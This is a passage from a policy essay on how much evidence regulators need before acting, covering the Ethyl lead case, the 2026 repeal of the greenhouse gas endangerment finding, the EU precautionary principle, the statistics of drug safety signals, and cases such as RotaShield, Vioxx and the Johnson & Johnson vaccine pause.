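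The majority also let the EPA count lead from every source together. Suppose food and exhaust each add 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 millilitres of a person's blood. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the combined 60 would be. If regulators had to show that each source was dangerous by itself, they could never regulate either.

### The dispute over the evidence

The EPA held that people's blood lead should stay below 40 micrograms, although symptoms of poisoning usually appeared only at 80 or more. It calculated that the air in parts of large cities contained enough lead to raise a person with an average diet to 40. Surveys within cities found more lead in the blood of people who lived with dirtier air, and the results of two laboratory experiments that accounted for diet roughly matched the EPA's calculations. The EPA admitted that it had only a hypothesis for children, that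 they swallowed dust containing lead from exhaust.

Wright thought this was enough. The EPA could rely on the "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, pointed to a survey of seven cities that the EPA had helped to fund. Of the 1,935 people tested, at most three had blood lead levels of 40 micrograms or more. In another study only one of 150 people did, and he was thought to drink moonshine whiskey. The EPA had dismissed the seven-city survey's comparison of lead in air and blood for ignoring other sources of lead, but then relied on studies with the same defect. Wilkey's main objection, which seems fair, was that the agency had picked its studies without saying why. An agency can build a strong case from weak studies only if it counts those on both sides and they don't all share one flaw.

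The EPA won partly because the court asked only whether its decision had a rational basis, meaning that a reasonable official could have reached it. Wright conceded that the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead. OSHA faced a harder test in the Benzene case four years later, when it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

Better data soon came from a national health survey that took blood samples from thousands of Americans between 1976 and 1980. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that the average blood lead level had fallen by 37% over those years, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, and that it had closely followed the decline in leaded petrol. By 1988–1991 the average was 2.8. Lead was also disappearing from food cans, so petrol can't explain the whole fall, but the claim that exhaust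 contributed little was no longer credible.

The survey supported Wilkey on one point. Fewer than 2% of Americans had even 30 micrograms, so very few adults can have exceeded 40. But this mattered less than everyone had assumed, because later research linked much lower levels to reduced intelligence in children. Since 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used 3.5 micrograms to identify children with unusually high exposure, and the average American in the late 1970s was well above that. The EPA was right to act, but its threshold for danger was far too high.

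### From lead to greenhouse gases

Congress adopted Wright's approach in 1977, when it rewrote several parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". An official applying those words has to make a forecast and defend it as reasonable, but doesn't have to show that anyone is ill.

Under one of the rewritten sections, the EPA "shall" set standards for new vehicles if, in its judgement, their emissions contribute to such pollution. In 2003 the agency refused to do this for greenhouse gases, partly because of scientific uncertainty. The Supreme Court ruled against it by five to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Stevens, who had also written the main opinion in the Benzene decision 27 years earlier, held for the majority that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. He also held that uncertainty excuses the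 EPA only if it is so profound that the agency can't make a reasoned judgement. The word "shall" required the EPA to regulate once it found a danger, whereas "may" in the fuel law had left it free in 1976 to do nothing about lead.

The EPA made its endangerment finding for six greenhouse gases in December 2009. Industry groups and some states objected that the agency had not said how much risk, or how much warming, counts as dangerous. The D.C. Circuit rejected the objection in 2012. Citing *Ethyl*, it held that the agency did not have to set a minimum level of risk or harm.

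The second Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the finding, and in August it proposed a repeal. On 12 February 2026, the EPA rescinded the finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (EPA, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The repeal took effect on 20 April (National Law Review, *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks*, 2026).

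The EPA's final reasons depend little on evidence about the danger. The agency mainly argues that the section doesn't cover global climate change, because "air pollution" means pollution that harms people locally or regionally. It also relies on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance (Nashashibi, *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards*). Third, it argues that regulating American vehicles would be futile, which amounts to claiming that *e*, the fraction of the loss averted in the expected-cost rule, is close to zero. This resembles Ethyl's argument that each source of lead should be judged alone, which the D.C. Circuit rejected in 1976.

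The challengers say that the EPA changed its evidence on futility between the proposal and the final rule. According to their motion of 29 July, the proposal relied on a draft report by a group of climate sceptics, while the final rule relied on a new analysis whose methods and data the agency had not previously disclosed. They asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo the work. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes the motion at length and ridicules it.

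The case has moved slowly. Menton (2026) complains in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that in April the court set deadlines only for preliminary motions, and by mid-August it had set no timetable for the main arguments. The case was still pending on 19 November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). If the EPA wins on its main argument, the low evidentiary threshold that Congress wrote in 1977 will still apply to lead or soot but not to vehicles' greenhouse gases, however strong the evidence.

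### Europe's rule against purely hypothetical risks

The European Union's treaties have based environmental policy on the precautionary principle since 1993 without defining it, so judges have had to decide how much evidence it requires. They answered most fully in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals in low doses to speed growth. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Doctors were beginning to need related drugs for hospital infections that little else could treat.

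In 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The Council, which represents the member governments, still banned it across the EU that December, and Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued.

The Court of First Instance upheld the ban on virginiamycin in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It held that an authority may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that has not been scientifically verified, or insist on zero risk, because no product could meet that standard. But the authority doesn't have to wait for proof that the risk is real or for people to fall ill. The risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". The data in this case included an experiment in which resistance spread between bacteria in live rats,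 although nobody had proved that resistance from virginiamycin on farms had made a patient's infection untreatable.

The court also allowed politicians to reject their own experts' conclusion if they gave reasons of at least equal scientific weight. Without that condition, a minister could overrule the experts on any question and justify it as a precaution.

The *Pfizer* test sets a minimum amount of evidence but doesn't say how drastic a measure that evidence can support. The European Commission had addressed this in its 2000 *Communication on the precautionary principle*. It asked for a scientific evaluation first, as complete as possible, and then treated the decision to act as a political one. Any measure should meet six conditions:

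- It is proportionate to the level of protection that the authority has chosen.
- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with measures already taken in similar cases.
- It follows an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- The authority reviews it as new scientific data appear.
- It can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

Courts have since enforced the requirement to examine costs. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a treated plant into its pollen and nectar. In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority found that some uses of three of them put honeybees at high risk, and that it lacked the data to decide on other uses. That May the Commission banned most uses on crops that attract bees, and in 2018 it banned all outdoor uses. Bayer challenged the 2013 restrictions in court and lost in 2018. On the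 same day, the same court largely annulled the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed their consequences before imposing them.

Bayer's case also settled that a company seeking approval for a pesticide must prove it is safe enough, while the Commission bears the burden of proof if it cuts an existing approval short. The court held that the Commission could meet this burden with solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about whether the pesticide still met the approval criteria. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021), adding that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment when the science is uncertain. This burden is far lighter than OSHA's but heavier than "purely hypothetical" might suggest, since the Commission had a detailed scientific review that identified specific risks.

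### The duty to go and find out

Once a government has restricted something as a precaution, it may have little reason to look for evidence that could prove it wrong. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) addresses this problem in Article 5.7. Members must normally base their restrictions on a risk assessment, but the article lets them adopt a provisional measure based on the information they have when there is too little evidence for an assessment. They must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time.

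Japan lost a case on this point in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, it made exporters prove separately for each variety of apple, cherry and several other crops that fumigation worked. The WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for evidence on whether variety affects how well fumigation works, even though almost four years had passed since the agreement took effect and the evidence would have been fairly easy to gather.

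In a second case in 2003, about a bacterial disease of apple trees, the Appellate Body held that Article 5.7 applies only when there is too little evidence to assess the risk. A government can't use it to keep a provisional measure in place merely because scientists remain uncertain after many studies.

The old Toxic Substances Control Act rewarded companies for not testing, whereas under Article 5.7 a government that avoids research can lose the right to keep its restriction. But the article doesn't require companies, which often hold the data, to share it.

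### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein objects to a strong version of the precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). This version requires governments to restrict any activity that might harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But the restriction might cause harm too, by making people poorer or pushing them towards a worse substitute. The principle then forbids the activity, the restriction and every half-measure in between. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they concentrate on one vivid danger and ignore the dangers of the remedy. He accepts weak versions, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but regards them as truisms.

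The end of leaded petrol, for example, left refiners needing another way to improve their fuel, and many added a chemical called MTBE. McGarity, a legal scholar, describes how MTBE eased the transition but contaminated groundwater that cities across the country used for drinking. Congress had partly foreseen such a problem. Under the 1970 law, the EPA could not prohibit an additive until it had found that emissions from the likely substitute would be less dangerous. The D.C. Circuit held that this duty didn't apply on its face, because the EPA was reducing lead rather than prohibiting it. The check would probably have missed MTBE anyway, because the chemical did its damage by leaking from storage tanks rather than through exhaust.

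Sunstein's logic is sound, but few of the laws discussed here are strong in his sense. *Ethyl* required a significant risk and *Pfizer* ruled out conjecture, so a speculative harm from the remedy would not have blocked the lead rules or the antibiotic ban. Only the Delaney Clause makes no allowance for the remedy's dangers, and it avoids the contradiction Sunstein describes because it applies only to cancer-causing additives. It is less clear whether anyone can state a general principle that avoids his objection and still helps officials decide when to act.

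In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner defended maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome, but only under four conditions. He took three from the philosopher John Rawls. The decision-maker must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and face other options that could end in disaster. Gardiner added a fourth, that the possible outcomes must be realistic, to exclude fanciful catastrophes.

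The BSE crisis of 1988 meets Gardiner's conditions on probability, disaster and realism, so whether his principle supports a precaution depends on the precaution's cost. A government can easily do without the £1.5 million needed to remove visibly sick cattle, so the principle supports removing them. It doesn't apply to slaughtering the national herd, because people would care a great deal about losing billions of pounds. Similarly, someone who expects new AI models to cure diseases will deny that the principle supports banning their development, but might accept that it supports a few weeks of testing before release.

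The precautionary principle gives answers mainly about precautions against disaster that require little sacrifice. It doesn't set an evidentiary threshold, because Gardiner doesn't say how much evidence is needed to consider an outcome realistic.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that an official using the principle must specify how much evidence is needed, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution follows. One version might be that the government should restrict an activity if a scientifically plausible mechanism could lead from it to a catastrophe. The same rule, applied at the same level of evidence, must not also condemn the precaution itself. If several precautions pass this test, the official should choose the least costly.

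This test answers Sunstein directly, and it works on real cases. When the EPA banned asbestos, asbestos-free brakes could plausibly have failed in cars designed for asbestos ones and killed many people. If a plausible mechanism for that many deaths justifies banning asbestos brakes, it also justifies banning the replacements in those cars, at least until somebody tests them. A ban limited to cars designed for the new brakes would have been easier to defend. The lead rules also pass the test, because in 1973 nobody had comparable evidence against the alternatives. MTBE later made that judgement look incomplete, but officials can apply the test only to dangers that somebody has noticed.

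The weakness is that an official can choose among several levels of required evidence that all pass the test. If any conceivable mechanism of harm is enough, nearly every precaution is ruled out by the same standard that justifies it. If harm must be probable, the rule is consistent but would not have protected anyone from BSE in 1988. Steel's principle rules out many levels between these extremes, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining levels to use.

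A legislature could still put the consistency test into law by requiring an authority to judge the likely substitute on the same evidence as the product. The 1970 fuel law came close to this, and its flaws could be fixed fairly easily by extending the duty to partial restrictions as well as bans, and to leaks as well as exhaust. The legislature would also have to say how much evidence against the product or the substitute is enough, or leave that to the courts, as Europe does with the phrase "adequately backed up".

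## Acting in steps as reports build up, as drug safety regulators do

Most of the laws discussed so far set one evidence threshold for one decision. Drug regulators work with several thresholds, because they can respond to a suspected side effect in many ways, from asking the manufacturer for data to taking the drug off the market. Weak evidence is enough for the mildest responses, and regulators are supposed to take stricter action as the evidence grows.

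Drug safety regulators act in steps because nobody can know all of a drug's side effects when it goes on sale. Before approval, companies usually test a drug in clinical trials on a few thousand people. If the drug severely injures one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including such an injury, and it would take about 30,000 people to raise that chance to 95%. A single case would still prove little, because people fall ill for other reasons. Trials also tend to be short, and they often exclude children, pregnant women and people with several illnesses.

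### Reports without a denominator

Once a drug is approved, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer tells them that someone fell ill after taking it. The sender doesn't have to show that the drug caused the illness. The FDA received about 770,000 reports on drugs in 2013, and its staff search them for safety signals.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a safety signal as information suggesting a new causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, that is likely enough to justify checking. An official who declares a signal therefore claims only that a suspicion deserves investigation.

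Regulators can't work out from a signal how common the side effect is. An incidence rate is the number of new cases divided by the number of people exposed, and a database of reports doesn't record how many people were exposed. Twelve reports of liver failure could come from ten thousand patients or ten million. The case count is unreliable too, because doctors don't report most side effects. They report most cases of paralysis after the oral polio vaccine but very few of the rashes that follow the measles vaccine. A news story can also inflate the count by prompting thousands of people to report symptoms they would otherwise have ignored.

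Regulators get round the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 500 concern one drug:

| | Reports naming the event | Reports naming other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 (*a*) | 488 (*b*) | 500 |
| All other drugs | 398 (*c*) | 99,102 (*d*) | 99,500 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of the drug's reports divided by its share of all other drugs' reports:

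PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (12/500) ÷ (398/99,500) = 2.4% ÷ 0.4% = 6.0

The event's share of reports is six times as high for this drug as for the rest of the database, but that doesn't mean the drug multiplies anyone's risk by six. If a scare about rashes brought in another 2,500 reports on the drug, the event's share would fall to 12 in 3,000 and the ratio to 1.0, although the drug would be as dangerous as before.

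Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed that a ratio deserves attention if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared value is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from what would be expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5% of the time. In the example above it is about 49, so the drug easily qualifies.

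Evans and his colleagues tried the rule on British reports about 15 new drugs and got 481 signals for 1996–98. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, and 13% probably came from the disease being treated, as when patients on a heart drug have heart attacks. The other 17%, about 80 signals, needed further work. Researchers still use the rule, though some now correct for the number of drug–event pairs they test, as in *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*.

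### Shrinking ratios that rest on few reports

A regulator's database can contain millions of possible pairs of drugs and events, most with one report or none. If chance alone would produce 0.0001 reports of a pair and one arrives, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 10,000. Ranking pairs by this ratio would put many chance results at the top.

Two papers from the late 1990s addressed this with Bayesian statistics, which combine new data with a prior expectation. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and Edwards, 1998) presented a method for the World Health Organization's database, and *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) described one for the FDA's reports. DuMouchel's method estimates the usual size of the ratios from the whole database and moves each pair's ratio towards it. This adjustment,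 called shrinkage, is strong when a pair has few reports and weakens as they accumulate.

*Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug, uses a simple version, which adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports. In the earlier example, 2.05 of the drug's reports would name the event by chance, so the 12 actual reports give a ratio of 5.9, which shrinks only to 4.9. The ratio of 10,000 from a single report shrinks to 3. The FDA, which routinely uses DuMouchel's method, says it shrinks that ratio further, almost to 1.

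Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it can also delay the detection of a real harm until more people are hurt. Under the European guideline, regulators should therefore apply clinical judgement throughout, and they may investigate a pair that no formula has flagged. Three well-documented cases of a very unusual illness can be more informative than fifty vague reports of headaches.

### Testing the same data every week

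Spontaneous reports are useful for finding unforeseen side effects. When regulators already suspect a particular harm, health records can be more useful, because they show how many people received a product as well as how many fell ill. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American healthcare organisations that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in 1990, later began checking such records every week to monitor new vaccines.

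Checking weekly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the vaccine is harmless, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Repeating the test as data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19% after ten tests and about 32% after fifty. With enough tests, a false alarm becomes nearly certain.

The Datalink's researchers took their solution from industry, where engineers use sequential tests to monitor production lines. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes the standard version, in which the researcher must specify one increase in risk beforehand, such as a doubling. For the Datalink, Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (maxSPRT), which removes that requirement.

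Let *μ* be the number of cases that would have occurred by now among vaccinated people if the vaccine were harmless, and *c* the number that did occur. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by *R*, then *c* follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, with mean *Rμ*. The probability of exactly *c* cases is e^(−*Rμ*) × (*Rμ*)^*c* ÷ *c*!. The test compares this probability at two values of *R*. One is 1, meaning no extra risk, and the other is whichever value fits the data best, which is *c*/*μ*. Dividing the second probability by the first and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio:

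LLR = *c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*) if *c* is greater than *μ*, and 0 otherwise

Researchers fix a critical value for the LLR before surveillance starts, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains. They base it on how many times they will look at the data, how much data they expect each time, and how large a chance of a false alarm they will accept. If they accept 5%, the LLR for a harmless vaccine has a 5% chance of exceeding the critical value at least once during surveillance. They declare a signal the first time the LLR exceeds it. They can look every week without raising the chance of a false alarm, because the calculation already allows for every look.

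If the researchers check continuously and plan to stop once *μ* reaches 10, the critical value is about 3.47. A single test at the end would need an LLR of only about 1.35, and the difference is what they pay for being allowed to stop early. The formula then gives these requirements:

| Cases expected if the vaccine is harmless | Cases needed for a signal | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8.0 |
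| 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 17 | 2.1 |

Surveillance can catch a very dangerous vaccine after four cases, but it needs much more data to detect one that doubles a small risk.

The 5% cap depends on *μ* being right. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* recounts that when the Datalink's researchers tested their system on older vaccines, it suggested that an old whooping cough vaccine caused fewer seizures than its replacement. Earlier trials had found the opposite. Recorded seizures had risen strongly over time, probably because clinics had become better at collecting records. The test also assumes that data from earlier looks don't change, and *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* examines what happens when late or corrected records break that assumption. The cap applies to one illness at a time, so an agency that monitors twenty illnesses should expect about one false alarm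 per harmless vaccine.

### The ladder of responses in American law

Until 2007, the FDA could do little about a safety signal except threaten to withdraw the drug. It could order studies of a drug already on sale only in a few situations, such as when it had approved the drug early on incomplete evidence. Otherwise it depended on what companies agreed to do. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which became law on 27 September 2007, expanded the FDA's power to order safety studies. The new power took effect the following March, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*.

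The Act's definition of a signal asks for very little. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, a "signal of a serious risk" is information, from reports, trials, published research or other scientific data, about a serious adverse event associated with a drug. An event can count "whether or not considered drug related". The FDA's powers over an approved drug then run roughly as follows:

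| What the FDA can do | What it must first find |
|---|---|
| Order a study | New information about a serious risk, and that existing reports and surveillance won't settle the question |
| Order a clinical trial | The same, and that a study won't settle the question either |
| Order a change to the label | New information that it thinks the label should include |
| Require a risk programme, such as leaflets for patients or letters to doctors | New information about a serious risk, and that the drug's benefits won't outweigh its risks without the programme |
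| Restrict who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug | That it would otherwise have to withdraw the drug, and that milder measures aren't enough |
| Withdraw approval | That the drug is unsafe, or that new evidence means nobody has shown it to be safe, after offering the company a hearing |

More severe actions require stronger evidence, but the law never states a probability for any step. For several of the harsher measures, the FDA has to explain why a milder one won't do. The FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011) applies this rule to research. The FDA can require a study that observes patients or animals only if existing reports won't be enough, and a trial that assigns people to treatments only if such a study won't be enough. The EPA's asbestos ban failed under a similar "least burdensome" requirement, but the FDA doesn't have to estimate the lives saved and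 money spent under every milder option.

The FDA's power to order label changes comes with deadlines. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the company has 30 days to propose a change or object, and discussions normally last up to 30 more days. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order and the company has 15 days to comply, so a dispute should end within about 90 days unless the company appeals. A company that breaks an order for a study or a label change may not sell the drug.

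The FDA may withdraw approval if new evidence means that the drug "is not shown to be safe", even without proof that it has harmed anyone. In principle, the company therefore still bears the burden of proof it carried at approval. But the hearing makes withdrawal slow, and companies usually take drugs off the market themselves first. In an emergency, the Health Secretary can suspend approval at once on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", and hold the hearing afterwards.

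Under the old Toxic Substances Control Act, a lack of data protected the company, but the FDA can order research on the grounds that it suspects a risk and has too little data to confirm it or rule it out.

### The European procedure

In the European Union, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) has handled safety signals since 2012. Its procedure, as the European Medicines Agency sets it out, has a different question at each stage:

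1. The agency, a national regulator or a company notices a signal and validates it, which means checking that the evidence for a possible causal link justifies further analysis.
2. A member of PRAC or a lead country decides within 30 days whether the committee should take it up.
3. PRAC ranks the signal by how serious the reaction is, how many patients take the drug, and what would happen to them if they stopped.
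4. If PRAC wants a full assessment, companies normally have two months to supply data, and the committee takes another two months to assess them.
5. PRAC recommends a response, which could be no action, a new study, a warning on the label, or a formal review that may end in suspension.

A company that discovers something urgent, such as an unexpected rise in deaths during a trial, must tell regulators within three working days. The guideline also lets regulators impose protective measures before the assessment is finished, if waiting would be dangerous.

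Early in an assessment, PRAC treats an unresolved suspicion as a reason to demand more data. At the end, if the committee can't establish a causal link, it classes the signal as refuted "at that point in time", and the drug stays on sale unchanged. The question can be reopened when new reports arrive. The burden of proof therefore shifts as the possible response becomes more disruptive, which isn't possible under a law with a single threshold.

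### RotaShield: acting on 15 reports

RotaShield was the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In trials before its approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The FDA approved RotaShield on 31 August 1998. The manufacturer, Wyeth, listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring.

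The CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* records that the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination by 7 July 1999, when doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. Before the vaccine existed, 51 infants per 100,000 in New York went to hospital with the condition each year. At that rate, 14 to 16 cases would have occurred by chance within a week of a dose. Only 12 of the reported cases had begun within a week, so the raw count was no higher than chance would produce, and maxSPRT would have given an LLR of zero.

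But the CDC knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see. It also had two small studies that measured rates in known populations of infants. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, after adjusting for age. That estimate was based on a single case, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. The Minnesota study found a very similar rate in the week after vaccination. Neither result was statistically significant.

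In mid-July the CDC advised doctors to postpone the vaccine until November. It acknowledged that the data did not establish that RotaShield caused the condition, but three weak sources of evidence all suggested that it might. Rotavirus is a winter disease in most of the United States, and the season was still four to six months away. Better data would arrive before then, and the delay would leave few infants unprotected.

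*Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* describes a larger investigation that researchers had already begun on 27 May, after only nine reports, comparing infants across 19 states. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. The CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* notes that the advisers voted on 22 October to stop recommending the vaccine. Experts who reviewed the evidence in 2001 put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

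The system worked about as well as it can here, but the right decision still depended on where the child lived. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States and roughly 600,000 worldwide, and most of those children would have been far safer with a vaccine carrying this risk than with none.

### Rofecoxib: five years on the market

The case of rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, went much worse. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain. In March 2000 Merck had the results of a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen.

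Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, not that rofecoxib had damaged them. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. But to explain the result, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, an implausibly large effect. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials in *The Lancet* and found that the data available by the end of 2000 already showed a heart attack risk 2.3 times as high with rofecoxib as in the comparison groups (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). This was much stronger evidence than the CDC had when it postponed RotaShield.

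The FDA did not get a warning about heart attacks onto rofecoxib's label until April 2002, two years after the VIGOR results. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told the Senate in 2005 that the agency could not dictate a label's wording and had to negotiate. The agency also could not order Merck to run a trial to settle whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. The answer came instead from a trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 taking the drug had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 taking a placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004.

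David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They multiplied risks from the trials by the number of patients who had used the drug, so the estimate depends on how well the trial participants represented ordinary patients. Even if the true number were a fraction of the estimate, the missed harm would be very large.

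Spontaneous reports were almost useless for detecting heart attacks caused by the painkiller, because older people with arthritis often have heart attacks anyway and a doctor who sees one has little reason to blame a drug. By contrast, intussusception is rare enough in young infants that a cluster in the week after vaccination stands out. A drug that doubles the rate of a common illness harms far more people than such a cluster does, but it is harder to detect from reports because each case looks ordinary.

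The rofecoxib affair was one of the main reasons for the 2007 Act. If the FDA had held the Act's powers in 2000, it could have ordered a trial and probably had a warning on the label within months. The agency would still have had to decide to use those powers, and a proper trial would have taken several years. Doctors would have gone on prescribing the drug during the trial unless the FDA restricted its use on the existing evidence, and ordering a study can be a way to postpone that harder decision.

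### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the FDA recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, as *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* recounts. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died.

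The six cases in 6.8 million doses alarmed the agencies because the women had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that form clots, as well as the clots themselves. Six clots alone would not have triggered maxSPRT, because if about one adult in 100,000 has such a clot each year, two or three would have occurred by chance in the fortnight after vaccination. But clots with low platelets are so rare that the expected number of cases was close to zero, and European regulators had just linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. Doctors also needed a warning quickly, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse.

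When the ten-day pause ended on 23 April, investigators had found 15 cases among about 8 million doses. All were in women, three of whom had died. The rate was about 7 per million doses for women under 50 and 0.9 per million for older women. The agencies let vaccination resume with a warning. In May 2022, with 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different vaccine. The FDA waited for far more evidence before imposing this lasting restriction than before the ten-day pause, though by then there were also plenty of other vaccines.

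Critics thought the pause was a serious mistake. Nate Silver, a statistician and journalist, predicted the same day that it would increase vaccine hesitancy and cause deaths. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked at about that time and then fell, but they would probably have fallen anyway, because by mid-April most of the people most eager to be vaccinated had already had a dose.

The surveys give the critics limited support. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports two large American surveys in which the share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant rose before and during the pause and levelled off afterwards. Since the rise began before the pause, the pause can't explain all of it. People who said the pause had made them less willing to get vaccinated tended to be reluctant about every COVID-19 vaccine, not only the paused one.

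Europe offers a better test, because some countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine in mid-March 2021 and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared the two groups and found no significant difference in later uptake of that vaccine or of all vaccines together. People in every country had heard about the clots, so the study can't measure how much the news itself frightened them, but it does suggest that pausing added little to their fear. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites research from Italy, where the suspension moved people from AstraZeneca's vaccine towards Pfizer's, a much smaller problem than if they had refused vaccines altogether.

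On this evidence, the pause probably did little lasting damage to confidence in vaccines generally, though it may well have damaged confidence in Johnson & Johnson's own. The pause also did little harm to access, for the same kind of reason as the RotaShield postponement. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses Americans had received, and most people could get a different one. Where it was the only vaccine available, the same six reports would have justified a warning to doctors but probably not a pause.

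### What the method needs

Drug regulators learn about rare harms from people who have already suffered them. If RotaShield injured one infant in 10,000, its first 1.5 million doses caused between 50 and 150 extra cases, depending on how many doses each infant received. A society can accept learning this way when each injury is small compared with the benefit to everyone else and the regulator can stop the product before the total grows large.

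The statistics also work only when there are very many similar exposures, and when people can recognise the injuries, count them and compare them with a normal rate. Rofecoxib met the first condition but not the second, at least for spontaneous reports, and stayed on sale for five years. A harm that happens once and kills a million people meets neither condition. It has no normal rate for comparison, and the first report comes too late to prevent it.

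Millions of people use the same AI chatbots, so a regulator with good incident reports could apply these methods to problems such as harmful medical advice or suicides that follow long conversations with a model. It could not use them to find out whether a model would help someone start a pandemic.

The FDA's legal powers are less limited than the statistics, because the agency can order research before anyone has been injured. It can act on data about chemically related drugs, or on laboratory results that indicate a potential for serious harm. An AI regulator could have similar powers and respond to a worrying test result by first ordering more testing. Harsher steps would be harder to justify, because in medicine they are usually based on a count of people harmed.

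## Presuming harm unless rebutted, as merger law does in young markets

Merger authorities can stop a deal without showing that it has harmed anyone, because they usually decide before the companies combine. They have to forecast the market with and without the merger, though only one of those futures will happen. Past prices and sales help with both forecasts in an old industry such as cement, but in a young market, where shares, prices and rivals are still unsettled, an authority may have little evidence except the companies' own plans.

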